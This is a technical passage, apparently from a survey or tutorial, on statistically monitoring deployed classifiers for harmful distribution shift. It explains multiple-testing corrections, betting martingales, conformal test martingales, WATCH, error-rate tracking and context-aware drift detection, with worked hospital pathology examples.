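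The *Suitability Filter* of Pouget and colleagues uses confidence scores to predict whether each answer is correct, then tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin that the user chooses. The test relies on the predictions remaining right on average after the shift, much as ATC relies on its threshold. The margin keeps trivial losses from raising alarms in large samples, but showing that a loss lies within it takes a lot of data. With real labels and a true error rate of 10%, it takes about 280 inputs to have an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 15%. Predicted correctness may require fewer inputs because it may vary less than real labels do, but it adds the risk that the predictions are wrong.

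### How closely the Detectron's harm matches lost accuracy

Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if classifiers that do well on the source disagree with each other more often on the target. Their definition sets no minimum size for the increase and doesn't involve the true labels on the target. In an appendix, they describe their aim as detecting shifts that lead to "unpredictable behavior" of models, which seems a better description than harm.

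The argument behind the critic's bound links disagreement to lost accuracy, but only in one direction. If the true labelling rule belongs to the model class and still applies to the target, then the rule is a classifier that does well on the source and disagrees with the model wherever the model is wrong. A rise in the model's error rate therefore implies that extra disagreement is possible. The converse doesn't hold, because the model may still be right where another classifier disagrees with it. So if a thorough search finds no extra disagreement, that is some evidence that the shift is harmless. The Detectron's search is brief and its windows are small, so a negative result from it is weaker evidence than this argument suggests.

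When the labelling rule changes, the copies' disagreement with the model no longer indicates whether its accuracy has fallen. If the pathologists adopt a stricter criterion, the copies still learn the old one from the source labels, so they disagree with the model no more often than before, even though its accuracy has dropped by 15 points.

The experiments don't show how often the Detectron raises an alarm over harmless shifts. Performance fell in all three of its main tests, so a detector that flagged every change in the inputs would have scored just as well. Nguyen and colleagues did separate their datasets by how much accuracy fell, and BBSD often raised alarms on those where it dropped only slightly or rose. Running the Detectron on those datasets, or on the rotated objects of COIL-100, would show whether disagreement is any more selective.

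## Monitoring a stream without too many false alarms

A deployed model keeps receiving inputs, so its users will usually want to test more than one window. If a hospital tests 20 independent windows at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. As Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if the user keeps repeating it.

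Adding each new input to the old ones and testing again also produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams with a constant average and computed a standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. A single check was wrong about 10% of the time at any sample size. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of streams with at least one error soon rose well above 10%.

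A Bonferroni correction works when the number of tests is fixed in advance. With 20 tests, each must have a false-alarm rate of 0.25% to keep the overall rate within 5%, and the window needed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation grows from 25 inputs to 53. If monitoring has no planned end, the user can give the i-th test a rate of 5% × 6/(π²i²), because these rates add up to 5%. The hundredth test then needs a p-value below 0.0003% to raise an alarm and a window of about 115 inputs to detect the same shift.

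### Choosing a window length

Large windows can detect smaller shifts than small windows can, but they react more slowly to large shifts. To compare window sizes fairly, suppose the user accepts one false alarm per 2,000 inputs on average. The false-alarm rate per window can then be 0.5% for windows of 10 inputs, 2.5% for windows of 50, and 10% for windows of 200.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Windows of 10 | Windows of 50 | Windows of 200 |
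|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 53 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 385 | 171 | 213 |
| 0.1 | 840 | 476 | 362 |

*Average number of inputs between a shift and its detection, for back-to-back windows, a normal score, one-sided tests and a shift that begins with a new window.*

No window length is best for every shift, and the user rarely knows the size of the shift in advance. Part of the problem is that each test uses only the data in its own window. If three windows in a row come close to the threshold, separate tests don't combine that evidence.

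### Betting against the null hypothesis

A sequential test keeps a running total of the evidence, and the user can check this total after every input. In many recent versions, including Kuang and Xia's, the total represents the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that a shift has happened.

Suppose half of all source patches have a confidence below 0.93. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new patch, bets 40% of it that the patch's confidence will be below 0.93. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If only the third of the first five patches has a confidence above 0.93, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.40, 1.96, 1.18, 1.65 and 2.30.

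Without a shift, wins and losses are equally likely, so each bet leaves the expected wealth unchanged. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 can grow large:

Pr[wealth ever reaches c] ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting when their wealth reaches 20. The bets are fair, so the average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their money alone would push the average above 1. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often the user checks it.

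The size of the stake affects power but not false alarms. If 80% of new patches fall below 0.93, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.8 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.6 = 0.167 per patch, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 18 patches. If only 60% do, the same stake is too large and the wealth tends to shrink, but with a 20% stake it would reach 20 after about 150 patches. Practical tests adjust the stake based on how earlier bets turned out.

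A test that allows checking at any time can need little more data than one with a fixed window. If the user knows that a shift would move a normal score by half a standard deviation, the best bet multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio of each input. The wealth then takes about 26 inputs on average to reach 20, close to the 25 that a single fixed window needs for 80% power.

### Adding up small batches

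Suppose patches arrive in batches of five, and four patches in each batch have a confidence below 0.93. Without a shift, 19% of batches would have four or more such patches, so no single batch is significant. But each batch multiplies the wealth by 1.4⁴ × 0.6 = 2.30, so after four batches the wealth is 28.

The p-value of any valid test can also be turned into a bet. One option is to multiply the wealth by 1/(2√p) after each window. This factor averages 1 when p is uniformly distributed. A p-value of 1% multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 10% by 1.58, and one of 50% by 0.71. Two windows with p-values of 1%, or seven with p-values of 10%, are enough for an alarm.

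For this to work, each p-value must remain valid whatever the earlier windows contained. Windows that share a small reference set don't meet this condition, a problem that Kuang and Xia's betting rule solves. The example with the median confidence has the same problem if the hospital estimates the median from 1,000 patches. The true share below the estimate typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, and a gambler who adapts the stakes could exploit that error and reach 20 after about 6,000 patches even with no shift.

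### Learning what to bet on

For images or text, the gambler also has to learn which feature to bet on. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, take one reference input x and one new input y in each round and multiply the wealth by

1 + λ[g(x) − g(y)],

where λ sets the stake and g is an estimate of the witness function from MMD, which is high where source data are more common. The estimate uses only earlier rounds. Without a shift, x and y are interchangeable and the average payoff is zero. If the samples arrive in batches of unequal size, the test averages g over each batch.

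The test needs no labels or permutations, but it needs fresh reference data in every round. If each window uses 20 reference inputs, a set of 10,000 lasts for 500 windows. In simulations with ten features, Shekhar and Ramdas shifted the mean of one feature by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. Their test stopped sooner for larger shifts, and the user didn't have to specify the size of the shift beforehand. An ordinary MMD test, which they ran for comparison, requires the user to choose a sample size first.

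The gambler can also bet on the output of a domain classifier. In *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023), each round tries the classifier on one input from either sample. The test updates the gambler's wealth before training the classifier on that input, so every input serves for both testing and training, and there is no need to split a window. On 802 photographs of faces with positive or negative expressions, this test and a sequential MMD test both reached full power, but the classifier-based test needed fewer photographs.

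*E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes a related test that bets all its wealth in each round according to the classifier's probabilities. This is ideal if the probabilities are correct, but if the classifier gives 95% to the wrong sample, the wealth falls by 90%, compared with 18% for a 20% stake. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that adjusting the stake gave more power when the classifier had to be learned from the data. Both tests need to know which inputs are new, but neither needs class labels such as "tumour".

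### Shifts that begin late

If a shift starts after a long quiet period, the gambler may have little money left. Suppose the gambler bets on a shift of half a standard deviation, but the shift begins only after 100 inputs. By then the wealth has typically fallen to about four millionths, and reaching 20 takes roughly 126 more inputs, instead of the 26 needed if the shift had been present from the start.

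One remedy is to divide the money among gamblers who start at different times. If one starts every 20 inputs and the k-th receives a share of 1/[k(k + 1)], the shares add up to 1 and the lifetime guarantee still holds. The sixth gambler starts when the shift does, with 1/42 of the money, and needs about 56 inputs to bring the total to 20.

Another remedy is CUSUM, a method from 1954, which here resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The lifetime guarantee no longer holds, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The user instead controls the average run length, the expected number of inputs before a false alarm. With an average run length of 2,000 and bets designed for a shift of half a standard deviation, standard approximations give average delays of 14, 36, 185 and 524 inputs for the four shifts in the window-length table. For the three larger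 shifts, these delays are about the same as those of the best fixed window, or shorter.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, bets on ranks. It scores how unusual each new input is, then computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. Without a shift, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4. The method needs no labels if the score depends only on the input.

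However, new inputs can hide the shift as they join the comparison pool. Suppose there are 100 reference scores and every shifted score is more unusual than all of them. After 100 shifted inputs, the p-values range from 0 to 0.5, and after 900 they range from 0 to 0.9, which is almost the range they would have without a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. A fixed reference set, like Kuang and Xia's, avoids it.

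Conformal martingales also react to harmless shifts. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. The model works well on young adults, so no alarm is needed. WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of patient has become and weights the reference patients accordingly. If young adults are now twice as common, each one in the reference set counts twice. The main martingale then bets on the model's errors, which requires labels, while another uses only the inputs.

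If both martingales react, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too severe for reweighting to correct. If only the main one does, the relation between input and label has probably changed. An ordinary conformal martingale raised alarms over a harmless shift in medical spending data, while the weighted one did not. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are right, but WATCH has to estimate them from the stream. Prinster and colleagues also found a counterexample to their original theorem and added the condition that new data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order.

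### Tracking the error rate

When labels arrive, even late, the user can monitor the model's error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's 2021 method computes an upper confidence bound on the source error rate and a lower confidence bound, valid at every check, on the error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the source error is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points, the method raises an alarm when the lower bound passes 17.5%.

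Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on corrupted handwritten digits in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits did enough harm to raise an alarm consistently, although to a person it looked like the mildest change.

One version of the method remains valid while the data drift, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. But after a long period of low error, that average can be slow to reflect a recent failure. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 patches, the average takes another 600 patches to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound takes even longer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks a running average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the task as finding a change point, and its expected delay is shorter when the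 loss rises more.

Farran's monitor also needs the outcomes, because it checks calibration, meaning whether outcomes occur as often as the model predicts. In a simulated benchmark, it detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives but took much longer to detect local drift. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the true errors with estimates from another model, so it again needs the assumptions that any label-free estimate of harm requires.

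Prinster and colleagues measured how long several methods took to detect a change in the relation between input and label.

| Data | Conformal martingale | Risk tracking | Martingale with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 | 197 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 | 241 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 | 289 |

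*Average delay in inputs over 200 runs, using the weighted versions. Methods without restarts have a 1% lifetime false-alarm rate, and those with restarts an average run length of 20,000.*

Without restarts, the martingales detected shifts three to five times as fast as risk tracking. The comparison slightly favours them, because they react to any change in the errors, while risk tracking needs evidence that the risk has risen. With restarts, the two methods were equally fast on the bike data. Processing inputs in batches of 50 added 85 to 96 inputs to the delay but took much less computing time. The experiment did not include an ordinary two-sample test on fixed windows.

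### Correlated inputs

Betting still requires independent evidence. Suppose all the patches from a slide fall on the same side of the median confidence because they share its staining. Half of all slides fall below the median, and nine patches from one of them multiply the wealth by 1.4⁹ = 20.7. The first slide alone would cause a false alarm half the time. Betting once per slide, on its average confidence, solves this but leaves far fewer bets.

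Overlapping windows create similar dependence because consecutive results share most of their inputs. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that dependence already present in the scores can be amplified by overlap or by a model that updates itself on the data it monitors.

Gradual drift is easier to handle if the reference data drift too. Shekhar and Ramdas's test remains valid when both distributions change over time, as long as they match in every round. A hospital could therefore compare its patches with those another hospital scanned on the same day, instead of with a stored reference set, which would not drift along with them.

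### Changes the user expects

Suppose a hospital scans urgent cases at night, and the classifier's confidence averages 0.92 by day and 0.84 at night. If the reference data contains equal numbers of day and night patches, its average is 0.88. A night-time window averages 0.04 below that, or 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.10, so a window of about 40 patches raises a false alarm on most nights. Making the test less sensitive would also cause it to miss real shifts.

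*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the user name a context that may change, such as the time of day, and tests for differences that the context doesn't explain. Its statistic is a version of MMD that mainly compares inputs with similar contexts. To set the threshold, the method estimates the probability that an input with a given context belongs to the window. It then uses these probabilities to reassign inputs at random, instead of shuffling them freely, so a night-time window still consists mostly of night-time inputs.

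In simulations, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms when the range of contexts narrowed even slightly, while the context-aware test's false-alarm rate stayed close to nominal. The context-aware test also had more power than an ordinary MMD test run on reference inputs chosen for their matching contexts.

The context can also be the model's own predictions, which allows for expected changes in the mix of users or classes. Cobb and Van Looveren tried this with ImageNet photographs in six broad categories. When the content of only one or two categories changed, their test had more power than ordinary MMD. When three or more changed, the two tests had about equal power. They didn't need class labels at test time.

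The test ignores changes in whatever the user chooses as context. If the hospital includes how ill its patients are, the test won't flag an influx of severe cases, even if the classifier does badly on them. The reference set must also cover every context that occurs in deployment, so including the season takes about a year of data. Because the method tests one window at a time, a user who runs it every night still has to correct for repeated testing or turn its p-values into bets.
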